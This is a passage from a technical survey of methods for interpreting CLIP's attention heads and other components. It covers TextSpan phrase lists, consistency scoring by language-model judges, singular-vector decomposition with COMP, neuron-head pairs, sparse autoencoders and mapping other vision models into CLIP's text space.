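- 3,498 random vectors that correspond to no text;
- 28,767 sentences that ChatGPT wrote about the individual ImageNet classes without naming them.

The general sentences gave higher accuracy than the common words or the random vectors at every list size. This suggests that descriptions of images match the heads' main directions better than arbitrary vectors do. The class-specific pool, about eight times as large, reached high accuracy with fewer phrases, but its advantage mostly disappeared at 60 phrases per head.

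### Heads with and without a clear theme

The table gives three of the top five phrases for several heads of ViT-L/14. Layers are numbered from 0 to 23 and heads from 0 to 15.

| Head | Apparent theme | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 11 | geolocation | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus", "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" |
| Layer 22, head 1 | shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
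| Layer 22, head 11 | colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | counting | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people", "The number fifteen" |
| Layer 20, head 0 | partly places | "Picture taken in Hungary", "Futuristic technological concept", "Playful siblings" |
| Layer 21, head 5 | none | "Inquisitive facial expression", "A photograph of a big object", "Burst of motion" |
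| Layer 23, head 9 | none | "ornate cathedral", "Image with a seagull", "A clover" |

Other heads have lists about letters of the alphabet, animals, seasons or clothing. One list describes textures, with phrases such as "Image with houndstooth patterns". Gandelsman and colleagues' main text places this list at head 12 of layer 23, but their full catalogue places it at head 0 of layer 22, and later work on the same model also labels that head "Patterns".

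Several heads can share a theme. At least four have lists dominated by colours (heads 0 and 9 of layer 21, heads 10 and 11 of layer 22), so this model has no single colour head. Three have lists that consist entirely of places. Other lists mix themes, such as the one for head 4 of layer 21, which covers dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls.

As a check, Gandelsman and colleagues retrieved the ImageNet images whose head contributions had the largest dot product with a chosen phrase. The images matched the text for the heads they selected, and in most cases for three randomly chosen heads. The comparison left out the images with the most negative dot products, so it checks only one end of each axis.

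The paper offers three possible explanations for the heads without a clear theme. Some heads may not encode any coherent property, the pool may lack phrases for the property a head encodes, or several heads may have a coherent role only in combination, which their separate lists would not reveal. The paper does not decide between these explanations. A better pool should reveal a theme if phrases are missing, while describing the summed output of several heads should help if they work together. The list for head 0 of layer 20 fits another possibility, that a single head encodes several unrelated properties.

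### Phrases, labels and roles

The phrases that TextSpan returns for a head are distinct from the label someone gives them and from the head's role. TextSpan computes the phrases from a given set of images and a given pool of candidate phrases. A person or a language model then summarises what the phrases have in common with a label, such as "colour". The role is the feature that the head encodes for the model's output. A claim about the role goes beyond the list of phrases because it implies that the output would change in a specific way without the head.

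The phrases listed for head 10 of layer 23 fit more than one label, because they include both groups of people and written numbers. Gandelsman and colleagues label the head "counting", while Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, describe it as specialised in numbers. The phrases alone can't show which label is right. A counting head should distinguish six dogs from two, and a head for numerals should distinguish a printed 6 from a printed 2. Basile and colleagues found that the head stood out on two image sets of digits, MNIST (handwritten) and SVHN (house numbers), which favours numerals but doesn't rule out counting.

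### The Concept Consistency Score

Labelling heads by hand is slow and subjective, so later work has tried to automate it. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) labelled five heads themselves and gave these to ChatGPT as examples for labelling the rest. They covered the last four layers of six CLIP models. They judged by hand whether each head's phrases fitted its label, and defined an association score as the share of heads with at least three fitting phrases. Heads shared a label less often in the larger models.

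Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, replaced the hand judgements with the Concept Consistency Score (CCS). The method takes a head's top five phrases $T_1, \dots, T_5$ and has ChatGPT produce a label $C_h$ for them. Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet) then judge separately whether each phrase fits the label. A phrase counts only if all three agree that it does:

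$$\mathrm{CCS}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbb{1}\left[\,T_i \text{ aligns with } C_h\,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so scores run from 0 to 5. Madasu and colleagues call a score of 5 high, 3 moderate, and 0 or 1 low. They use these groups to choose heads for pruning. In ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, 21 of the 64 heads score 5 and one scores 0. In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, 8 of 48 heads score 5.

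To validate the judges, one of the researchers assessed 100 phrases from three models against their labels. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect) between 0.813 and 0.827. But the sole annotator was an author, and the comparison tests only whether a phrase fits its label, not whether the label is informative or the phrases describe the head well.

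Uninformative labels are a problem because they can receive full scores. Head 5 of layer 21 and head 9 of layer 23 both received the full score of 5 as "Descriptive", though their phrases seem to have nothing in common. Head 5 of layer 22 scored 5 as "Visual", with phrases that include "An image of cheeks" and "Vibrant vitality", and a fourth head scored 5 as "Descriptions". Almost any phrase in the pool is descriptive, so unanimous agreement among judges doesn't guarantee an informative label. Without these four heads, the share with a full score falls from 33% to 27%. The counting head did not receive a full score.

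The two studies also allow a direct comparison, since one can add up the shares of heads with a CCS of 3, 4 or 5. Both columns below then give the percentage of heads with at least three fitting phrases:

| Model | Judged by hand (2024) | Judged by three language models (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 44 | 75 |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 15 | 63 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 35 | 79 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 17 | 77 |
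| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 45 | 66 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 56 | 84 |

The newer figures are higher for every model, even though a phrase now has to satisfy three judges. The ranking also differs: the two large models came first by hand, but OpenAI's large model is fifth in the newer column. The kappa values make it unlikely that lenient judges are the whole explanation. Broader labels in the 2025 study could produce the same pattern, because it is easier to fit three phrases under "Descriptions" than under "Textures". A consistency score measures how well a list and a label fit together, so it can rise without any change in the head.

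### Dependence on the pool

TextSpan can only return phrases that are in the pool. *From Weights to Concepts* gives the example of a direction that means "a red apple" when the only available concepts are "red" and "apple", where picking the closest match would lose half the meaning. TextSpan can select both words in turn, but its list wouldn't show that the head responds to the combination.

The number of phrases in the pool for each feature also matters. A head's list can contain five colours only if the pool has at least five colours with sufficiently different vectors. Gandelsman and colleagues added colours and letters after seeing early results, which made it easier for colour and letter heads to show a clear theme. If the pool has only one phrase for what another head encodes, such as the sharpness of shadows, that phrase may come first and four unrelated ones may follow, so the head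 would appear to have no theme.

Wording is another source of variation. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) examines failures caused by small changes in wording that preserve a text's meaning, and suggests that the geometry of CLIP space makes the encoder sensitive to them. This geometry can also interfere with the removal of near-synonyms, because CLIP's loss compares images with texts but never texts with each other. *Cross the Gap* (2025) points out that two texts for the same concept can both be at distance $r$ from an image and still be anywhere from 0 to $2r$ apart. In the example, TextSpan dropped "crimson" because its vector was close to that of "red". The training loss does not directly ensure that synonyms are this close, so a list may contain the same idea twice.

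### Dependence on the images

TextSpan describes how a head's output varies over a particular set of images, so it misses any variation that those images don't produce. If the toy dataset contained only the last two images, with outputs (0, 1) and (0, −1), the variances would be 0 for "red", 0.36 for "crimson" and 1 for "round", and the same head would look like a shape head.

Basile and colleagues measured how much the principal components of a head's output change from one image set to another. For each head, they computed these components on ImageNet and on 13 other image sets, which included sketches, textures, street signs, digits and random noise. They matched each set's components to ImageNet's, weighted them by size, and combined the cosines between matched components into a similarity score from 0 to 1. Heads in the early layers of an OpenCLIP ViT-L had almost the same components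 on every set. Similarity fell with depth, and in the last layers only a few heads per image set kept a high similarity to ImageNet.

These late heads are the ones that TextSpan describes. On ImageNet, for example, it describes head 11 of layer 22 with greys and other colour phrases. Basile and colleagues found that this head's components were extremely different on a set of black-and-white sketches. It is reasonable to expect different phrases there too, although the similarity measure compares directions, not descriptions. The image sets ranked in nearly the same order of similarity to ImageNet for all the models they tested (average correlation 0.97), so the differences seem to come largely from the images.

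### The gap between image and text vectors

TextSpan uses text vectors to name directions in image vectors, but CLIP places these two kinds of vector in separate regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) measures the gap as the distance $\|\bar{u} - \bar{v}\|$ between the average image vector $\bar{u}$ and the average text vector $\bar{v}$. In its experiments, the gap mostly shrank as either encoder grew, but rose slightly for the largest encoders.

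Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) surveys earlier work, including one account in which the outputs of untrained networks already form narrow, separate cones that training fails to bring together. Other experiments found that neither the starting point nor differences in the data explain the gap, which suggests that the contrastive loss may be responsible. This loss has a temperature setting that controls how sharply it penalises mismatched pairs that are close together, and *Cross the Gap* reports that lower temperatures give larger gaps.

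The gap harms TextSpan only in certain directions. A constant shift in the head's outputs has no effect, because it doesn't change the variance. But a shift $g$ shared by all the text vectors changes the dot product of phrase $t$ with output $c_k$ to $\langle t, c_k\rangle + \langle g, c_k\rangle$. The second term is the same for every phrase but differs between images. If the head's outputs vary along $g$, the shift can change which phrase TextSpan picks.

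In the toy example, adding (0, 2) to all three text vectors gives variances of 4 for "red", 4.66 for "crimson" and 4.5 for "round". "Crimson" now comes first, though its vector, (0.8, 2.6), points mostly along the roundness axis. If the shift were at right angles to everything the head outputs, the initial projection of the phrases would remove it. The published algorithm doesn't subtract the average text vector, so how much the gap distorts a list depends on the head. *From Weights to Concepts* corrects for the gap before matching directions to phrases.

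*When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) cites several studies in which a smaller modality gap did not always lead to better performance. These studies concern tasks such as classification and don't show whether shrinking the gap would make descriptions of heads more accurate.

### Tests of stability

If a label reflects the head, it shouldn't depend much on the details of the method. Basile and colleagues provide some evidence by comparing TextSpan with matching pursuit, a much older family of greedy algorithms from signal processing. They prove that TextSpan is equivalent to one member of this family, simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, apart from two details. TextSpan first restricts the phrases to the head's output space, and it selects by variance, whereas the older algorithm sums the absolute values of the dot products. The proof also shows that subtracting the chosen direction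 from the remaining phrases doesn't affect which phrase is chosen next. In the toy example, the "crimson" vector has a dot product of only 0.6 with (0, 1) even before the subtraction. The subtraction keeps the chosen directions at right angles, so nothing is counted twice in the reconstruction.

The same approach works outside CLIP. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca et al., 2025) applied simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit to heads of the language model Mistral-7B. Instead of a description pool, it used the vectors with which the model scores possible next tokens. One head's top five tokens were all names of months. Projecting the outputs directly onto the token vectors gave noisier and more repetitive lists, which supports removing each winning direction before choosing the next.

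For their main comparison in CLIP, Basile and colleagues used the same model and pool of phrases as Gandelsman and colleagues. They ran TextSpan on each head's full output and a single-vector version of matching pursuit on only the head's first principal component. Each method returned five phrases. They scored agreement as the number of standard deviations between the similarity of the two lists and the average similarity of TextSpan's phrases to the whole pool.

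The lists for head 8 of layer 22, the letters head, were nearly identical and agreed by almost five standard deviations. For other heads, the phrases differed substantially, even when they shared a general theme. Low agreement means that no single direction accounts for what the head does. It doesn't show that TextSpan's list is wrong, because the two methods received different inputs.

The size of the principal components also limits how much of a head's variance a short list of phrases can explain. Basile and colleagues found that the first component explains about 50% of a head's variance in the early layers but only about 10% in the late ones. No single phrase can explain more than the first component does, so five phrases can explain at most about half of the variance of an average late head. All the labels and consistency scores above are based on five phrases.

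Published lists for the same LAION-trained ViT-L/14 allow two further comparisons. Madasu, Lal and Howard print the same five phrases as Gandelsman and colleagues for head 5 of layer 23. Their list for head 6 of layer 21 differs in one phrase, with "A leg" in place of "Serene countryside sunrise". Repeating the procedure gives similar lists, at least for these two heads, but changing the pool of phrases or the images would be a harder test. The method in *From Weights to Concepts* uses no images, and it returns "late december" and "barren trees in winter" for the strongest direction of head 7 in layer 22. TextSpan's list for that head begins with "Serene winter wonderland" and goes on to spring, autumn and summer, so in this case the seasonal theme doesn't seem to depend on ImageNet's photographs.

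## Descriptions of units smaller than a head

TextSpan produces one list of phrases per head. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, object that CLIP has few heads compared with the number of concepts it could learn, so each head encodes several and becomes hard to interpret. The list for head 0 of layer 20 in ViT-L/14 fits this objection, since it includes both Hungary and playful siblings. Even a correct label can also be too coarse. For example, an engineer who wants to change only how a model handles red needs to know which part of a colour head to edit.

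### Splitting a head by its weights

*From Weights to Concepts* divides a head using only the model's parameters. Its method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), applies singular value decomposition (SVD) to the matrix $W_{VO}$ from the decomposition of heads, known as the value-output matrix:

$$W_{VO} = U\Sigma V^{\top} = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^{\top}$$

The left singular vectors $u_j$ are orthonormal, as are the right singular vectors $v_j$. The singular values $\sigma_j$ are non-negative and in descending order. In ViT-L/14, $r$ is 64, so the 64 heads of the last four layers have 4,096 pairs of singular vectors in total.

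Applying the factored matrix to the tokens shows what each pair does. If each token $x_i$ is a row that multiplies the matrix from the left (the earlier equations used columns), the head's output for the class token is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, x_i W_{VO} = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \sigma_j \Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \langle x_i, u_j\rangle\Big)\, v_j^{\top}$$

For each pair, the head takes the dot product of $u_j$ with the attention-weighted average of the tokens, multiplies it by $\sigma_j$, and adds that multiple of $v_j$ to its output. Researchers therefore call $u_j$ a direction the head reads and $v_j$ a direction it writes. For example, if $\sigma_j$ is 3 and all the attention goes to one patch whose dot product with $u_j$ is 2, the head adds $6v_j$. If the dot product were −2, it would add $-6v_j$.

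To compare these directions with phrases, SITH maps them into CLIP space through the final normalisation and the output projection. It then corrects for the modality gap by subtracting the average image vector from each direction and the average text vector from each phrase. The paper calls the method "data-free", and the factorisation needs no images, but naming the directions requires the average image vector, which comes from CC12M, a large collection of captioned images.

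### How COMP chooses phrases

SITH describes each direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases with non-negative weights. The algorithm that picks them, COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit), belongs to the same family of greedy methods as TextSpan. Let $r_{k-1}$ be the part of the direction that the first $k-1$ phrases leave unexplained, and $S_{k-1}$ the set of those phrases. COMP gives every remaining phrase $\gamma$ the score

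$$\mathrm{score}(\gamma) = \langle r_{k-1}, \gamma\rangle + \frac{\lambda}{|S_{k-1}|}\sum_{s \in S_{k-1}} \langle \gamma, s\rangle$$

and adds the phrase with the highest score. The first term favours phrases that explain what is left over. The second, which is zero for the first phrase, favours those similar to the phrases already on the list, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. After each choice, COMP recalculates all the weights to bring the sum as close as possible to the direction.

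Suppose COMP has already chosen "red". "Scarlet" has a dot product of 0.2 with the unexplained part and 0.8 with "red", while the values for "telephone" are 0.3 and 0.1. With $\lambda = 0$, COMP picks "telephone", because 0.3 is greater than 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the value used for the paper's examples, "scarlet" scores 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.44 and "telephone" scores 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.33, so COMP picks "scarlet".

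A real example is the direction that head 8 of layer 23 writes with its largest singular value. COMP describes it as 0.314 "pink red", 0.157 "red telephone", 0.150 "red and white factors", 0.147 "scarlet reds" and 0.137 "red background". The odd wording comes from the description pool, ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge with 1.35 million entries. *From Weights to Concepts* summarises the head's five strongest pairs as follows:

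| Pair | Direction read | Direction written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellowish | red |
| 2 | orange | purple |
| 3 | yellow | blue |
| 4 | light green | orange |
| 5 | brown | yellow-blue |

The descriptions in the "read" column are less reliable than those of what the head writes. The output projection is meant for the class token after the last layer, but the head reads its input before that point. *From Weights to Concepts* finds that phrases reconstruct the left vectors slightly less well and gives this mismatch as the reason. In the first row, the phrase with the largest weight in the "yellowish" description is "ground zeroes", so the row may not mean that a yellowish patch pushes the image representation towards red, which would be odd for a head that handles colour.

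Reversing the signs of both $u_j$ and $v_j$ leaves their product unchanged, but a non-negative mix of phrases for $-v_j$ would differ in meaning from the one for $v_j$. Each description therefore covers only one end of an axis.

All five pairs concern colours, which is partial evidence against the objection that heads mix unrelated concepts. The strongest directions of other heads also share a theme, such as materials, letters or people. The TextSpan list for head 11 of layer 21 includes places as far apart as Arizona, Cyprus and Seoul. One of the head's directions is described by "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "sandiego", so here the smaller unit is more specific, covering one stretch of coast. But a singular vector can also mix concepts, as in the materials head, where one direction is described by "comforting drink", "steel wines" and "stainless iron".

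### Tests of the descriptions

*From Weights to Concepts* measured fidelity as the cosine between a direction and its reconstruction from phrases, and interpretability as GPT-5-mini's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the phrases fit together. Taking the nearest phrases gave coherent lists but poor reconstructions, which hardly improved with more phrases. Ordinary non-negative matching pursuit, which is COMP with $\lambda = 0$, reconstructed the directions well but often chose unrelated phrases. COMP gave the best balance of fidelity and interpretability in each of the last four layers, and both measures rose towards the final layer.

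The coherence ratings are weaker evidence than the fidelity scores. COMP selects phrases that are similar to one another, so a judge is likely to find them similar. The nearest-phrase lists also show that a coherent description can leave most of a direction unexplained. Even with 50 phrases, no method reconstructed every direction perfectly, but replacing all the written directions in the last layer with their reconstructions barely changed zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and three smaller datasets. This suggests that the phrases keep most of what classification uses, though the other 23 layers were left unchanged.

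The paper also compares SITH with TextSpan by retrieving the CC12M images that best match each direction and having a vision-language model judge whether they fit the description. SITH's descriptions scored well in all four layers. TextSpan's were coarser and missed part of what the heads did, even when TextSpan used ConceptNet as its pool.

A second comparison used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against backgrounds from the wrong habitat. GPT-5-mini rated how strongly each of the 4,096 descriptions referred to an outdoor place, and the researchers set the singular value to zero wherever the rating was at least 3 out of 5. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Setting whole heads to zero based on their TextSpan descriptions gave 68.0%, and removing the same number of singular vectors at random gave 45.1%. The descriptions clearly identify something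 relevant, but the advantage over whole heads is small. In the original TextSpan experiment, accuracy rose from 48% to 73%, so the ranking of the two methods may depend on how one removes the heads.

### What the weights cannot show

In the equation for the head's output, $\sigma_j$, $u_j$ and $v_j$ are fixed, but the sum in brackets depends on the image. It combines the attention weights with the match between the tokens and $u_j$, and neither can be computed from the value-output matrix alone. So a direction with a large singular value may contribute almost nothing if the tokens that the head attends to rarely point along $u_j$. TextSpan avoids this problem because it uses the head's actual outputs.

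It is also unclear whether singular vectors are the right units. SVD forces the written directions to be orthogonal, but a model need not represent orange as orthogonal to red. When two singular values are equal, any rotation of their vectors gives an equally valid factorisation and a different pair of descriptions. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reviews several studies of language models in which the features used by a head tend to line up with its singular vectors, and says the reasons need more investigation. Its own analysis concerns the query-key matrix, which determines where a head attends, so it supports SITH only by analogy.

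### Fine-tuning and the stability of directions

Because SITH works on weights, it can compare a model before and after fine-tuning. *From Weights to Concepts* fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 separately on datasets of flowers, pets and birds, for 10 epochs each. It repeated this with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by restricting each weight update to a low-rank matrix. In both cases, the directions the heads write changed very little. The paper concludes that fine-tuning mostly reweights existing directions and does not learn entirely new ones.

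It also applied SVD to the change in each matrix, $\Delta W = W_{VO}^{\text{after}} - W_{VO}^{\text{before}}$. GPT-5-mini judged most of the resulting directions relevant to the new task. The descriptions of these directions included "alpine flowers" for the flower model, and "black catbird" and "chiffchaff" for the bird model.

"Reweighting" is a slightly loose term for this. If fine-tuning changed only the singular values, $\Delta W$ would have the same singular vectors as the original matrix, but the paper's conclusion mentions task-specific changes of direction. Its similarity measure also gives more weight to directions with large singular values, so a new direction with a small singular value would barely affect the score. The researchers updated only the value and output matrices of the last four layers, which also favours stability. The result shows that CLIP can adapt to these tasks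 with small changes to its late heads, but training the whole network for longer might alter them more.

### Neuron-head pairs in ResNet-based CLIP

Bu and Gandelsman split heads according to the neurons that feed into them. They studied the CLIP models whose image encoder is a ResNet, a convolutional network. These models apply a non-linear function after every addition to the residual stream, so the contributions of early layers do not add up to the output. Only the final attention layer, which combines all image locations into one vector, can be decomposed.

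Let $z_{i,n}$ be the activation of neuron $n$ at location $i$, and $w^{n,h}$ the row of head $h$'s value-output matrix that belongs to this neuron. Then

$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = \sum_n \sum_h \Big(\sum_i \alpha_i^h\, z_{i,n}\Big)\, w^{n,h}$$

Each neuron-head pair contributes a number that depends on the image, multiplied by a vector that does not. Replacing every pair's contribution with an approximation along one direction left ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%, while doing the same for whole neurons lowered it to 66.9%. For the pairs, this follows almost directly from the equation, although Bu and Gandelsman present it as a finding. A neuron needs several directions because its output passes through all the heads, whose relative attention changes from image to image. The second-order effects of neurons in vision transformers have the same form, so one could split them into pairs in the same way.

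The sparsity of the pairs is more informative. Mean-ablating all but the top 20% of pairs reduced accuracy by only about 5%. When only the top 10% were kept, pairs gave almost 38% higher accuracy than neurons.

Pairs can also be more specific than the neuron alone. Neuron 624 responds most strongly to butterflies, while its pair with head 21 responds most strongly to butterflies on clothing. TextSpan's top words for head 21 alone are "slr", "vantage" and "jetta", which have no obvious common theme. The text description of the pair includes "butterfly", "roses" and "grizzlies" but nothing about clothing, so this more specific meaning is visible only in the images. Other pairs still respond to unrelated things.

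Bu and Gandelsman also used the pairs to label image regions by class, and scored the results by their overlap with the correct regions. Heads alone scored 24.7%, neurons alone 16.5% and the pairs 26.2%. This modest gain over heads required 20,000 pairs per class. With 100 pairs, the score was only 20.0%, so the gain doesn't come from a few easily named units.

### Learned dictionaries

Singular vectors and neuron-head pairs come directly from the model's weights. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its units from activations. It is a small network that reproduces a vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. A common version is

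$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the others to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary's entries, or atoms, and training makes $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$. Transcoders have a similar structure but stand in for MLP blocks. When Ding and colleagues replaced all 12 MLP blocks of CLIP with transcoders, zero-shot accuracy on icons fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%. Chatzoudis (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, predicts each block's output from learned units in the preceding layers too. This preserved CLIP's zero-shot accuracy and sometimes improved it, although a replacement that outperforms the original must differ from it in some way.

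*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* gives the broadest account of what such atoms represent in vision. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a supervised vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2, then described about 6,600 atoms by hand. In the supervised model, atoms for colours and lines dominate the early layers, while atoms for objects and their parts are more common in later layers. One atom in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of various animals. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found atoms easier to interpret than neurons in every layer. Small sets of atoms also accounted for more of a model's class score than small sets of neurons. In CLIP, the averages across set sizes were 82.3% for atoms and 32.4% for neurons.

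These atoms describe the residual stream, so an atom for foreheads doesn't show which head or MLP block supplied the information. Identifying the source takes a further step, such as comparing a head's output with a dictionary, which Basile and colleagues do to find specialised heads.

A more basic objection is that training the same autoencoder again can produce a different dictionary. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the starting values, and estimated that about half the concepts in a vision model's dictionary might reappear. It proposed a more stable design, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that the runs compared in the earlier paper began with identical dictionaries, so their similarity at the end can't show that training makes different dictionaries converge.

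*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the problem to the encoder, which calculates the atoms' weights in a single pass and often gets them slightly wrong. Their method optimises the weights separately for each input, which makes training slower. For CLIP ViT-B/16, with dictionaries of 12,288 atoms, about 9,000 atoms had close counterparts in the other runs, compared with about 4,000 for a standard autoencoder. Some of the extra atoms were more specific. The standard dictionary had one atom for beer bottles, while theirs had separate atoms for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses.

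Consistency between runs does not prove that the atoms are the units the model uses. On artificial data with a known dictionary, Choi and colleagues found that more consistent methods recovered the dictionary more accurately (a correlation of 0.90), but CLIP has no known dictionary to compare against. Their method's atoms were not always more useful than a standard autoencoder's for identifying image classes. With five atoms per class on DINOv2, their method scored 0.50 and the standard autoencoder scored 0.53.

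In language models, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that most atoms reappear across training runs, but an unstable minority remains even after training on 10 billion tokens. In dictionaries trained on a network with random weights, most atoms were unstable, which suggests that stable atoms reflect something the original model learned. Unstable atoms can also have plausible descriptions, so a plausible description doesn't show that another training run would find the same atom.

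## Translating components of other models into CLIP's text space

DeiT, DINO and Swin have no text encoder, so TextSpan has no phrase vectors to compare with their components' contributions. The usual solution is to learn a map into CLIP space by running the same images through CLIP and the other model and comparing their outputs.

### One map for the whole representation

The simplest version learns a single map from a model's final image representation to CLIP's. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, choose a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ that minimise

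$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \left\| W^{\top} f_s(x) + b - f_t(x) \right\|_2^2$$

where $f_s(x)$ is the model's representation of image $x$, $f_t(x)$ is CLIP's, and $D$ is ImageNet's training set. They allow nothing more flexible than a matrix and a constant, because a more powerful map could change the meaning of what it translates.

This map lets a model trained without captions do zero-shot classification using CLIP's text vectors. Self-supervised vision transformers trained only on ImageNet reached 85% accuracy at sorting images into 17 broad categories. Most models did little better than guessing on digits, but most beat CLIP on colours. The colour test had only 11 images, each a plain patch of one colour.

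The result for digits could mean that the models don't encode them, as Moayeri and colleagues suggest, or that a map learned from ImageNet photographs doesn't preserve them. Likewise, if a component's description contains no phrase about digits, the component may not encode them, or the translation may have lost them.

Moayeri and colleagues applied their map only to the final representation, but the same matrix can translate each component's contribution $c_i$ into $W^{\top}c_i$. The dot product of a phrase vector $t$ with this translated contribution equals $(Wt) \cdot c_i$, so each phrase has the same direction, $Wt$, in the model's own space for every component.

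They also tried training the map as an ImageNet classifier, with CLIP's text vectors for the class names as fixed weights. This was about 5% better on datasets related to ImageNet but about 11% worse on unrelated ones, such as datasets of textures, colours and house numbers. A map trained on labels can discard anything that doesn't help separate the classes, so matching CLIP's image representation is the safer objective for descriptions that mention colour or texture.

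### A separate map for each component

Balasubramanian and colleagues use that objective in their method, CompAlign, but give each component its own linear map $f_i$. They minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\right] + \lambda \sum_i \left\| f_i^{\top} f_i - I \right\|_F$$

The first term is the average cosine distance between the sum of the translated contributions and CLIP's representation of the same image. The second is a penalty that is zero when a map preserves all lengths and angles. Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

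DeiT has 66 maps, one for each of the 65 components and one for the combined remainder. Training needs no labels. It made at most one pass over ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with $\lambda = 1/768$. The researchers loosely tuned the settings on DeiT using cosine similarity and kept them for the other models.

The penalty follows from two conditions on the maps. For any vectors with $\|u\| \le \|v\|$:

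1. Within a component, $\|f_i(u)\| \le \|f_i(v)\|$.
2. Between components, $\|f_i(u)\| \le \|f_j(v)\|$.

The first condition is meant to ensure that if a component's output varies more with shape than with texture, its translation does too. The second should stop a map from making a small contribution look larger than a big one. Theorem 1 states that the two conditions together imply $f_i^{\top} f_i = kI$, with the same constant $k$ for every component.

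The proof is short. If $u$ and $v$ have equal length, the first condition applies in both directions, so $f_i(u)$ and $f_i(v)$ also have equal length. All vectors of length 1 therefore end up with some common length $c_i$, and by linearity $\|f_i(u)\| = c_i\|u\|$ for every $u$. Setting $u = v$ in the second condition, again in both directions, makes $c_i$ the same number $c$ for all components. Lengths determine dot products through the identity

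$$u \cdot v = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\|u+v\|^2 - \|u-v\|^2\right)$$

so $f_i(u) \cdot f_i(v) = c^2\,(u \cdot v)$ for all $u$ and $v$. This is possible only if $f_i^{\top} f_i = c^2 I$. (The published proof prints a plus sign in place of the minus in this identity, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) The penalty sets $k$ to 1, which costs nothing because cosine similarity ignores the overall length.

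An exact solution exists only if CLIP's space has at least as many dimensions as the source model's space. CLIP's ViT-B/16 outputs 512 numbers and DeiT's base model outputs 768, so a linear map from DeiT's space to CLIP's must send some non-zero vectors to zero. This matters little for attention heads, because each head's contributions vary in only about 64 dimensions, and a map can preserve lengths within those dimensions. It could matter more for MLP blocks, whose outputs have no such limit.

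### Does preserving lengths preserve roles?

Theorem 1 is correct, but its conditions don't guarantee that a component keeps its role. Suppose shape has the direction (1, 0) and texture (0, 1) in both DeiT's space and CLIP's. Swapping the two coordinates preserves every length and angle, so it satisfies both conditions exactly, but a component that varies with shape would then get a description about texture. The conditions rule out stretching but allow any rotation or reflection, so finding the right one depends entirely on the alignment loss.

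The conditions may also be too strict. If stripes cause twice as much variation in DeiT's representation as in CLIP's, relative to other features, an accurate translation has to shrink the stripe direction, which the penalty discourages.

Moayeri and colleagues provide some evidence that models differ in this way. A length-preserving map that carried one model's representations onto another's would match their principal components in order of size. They found roughly this one-to-one match for the largest components among CLIP models, among supervised ResNets and among self-supervised ResNets, but not among supervised vision transformers, including small versions of DeiT and Swin. If models with the same objective and data differ in which directions vary most, DeiT and CLIP probably do too. This evidence concerns whole representations, so it doesn't show how far from orthogonal the right map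 for any single head would be.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

The alignment loss depends only on the sum of the translated contributions, so errors in the individual maps can cancel out. Suppose a model has two heads, and both add $(a, 0)$, where $a$ varies from image to image. The correct translation leaves both unchanged. If one map rotates its head's output by 60° and the other by −60°, the results are $(0.5a, 0.87a)$ and $(0.5a, -0.87a)$. These add up to $(a, 0)$, which has the same direction as the correct sum, $(2a, 0)$, so the cosine loss is unchanged. The penalty is also still zero. But three quarters of each head's variance now lies along the wrong axis, and TextSpan would base its first phrase on these distorted outputs.

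In a model with more components, halving the pair's joint contribution would change the total, so a rotation this large would raise the loss. Smaller rotations raise it very little. For example, rotating the two heads by 20° in opposite directions shrinks their sum by only 6%.

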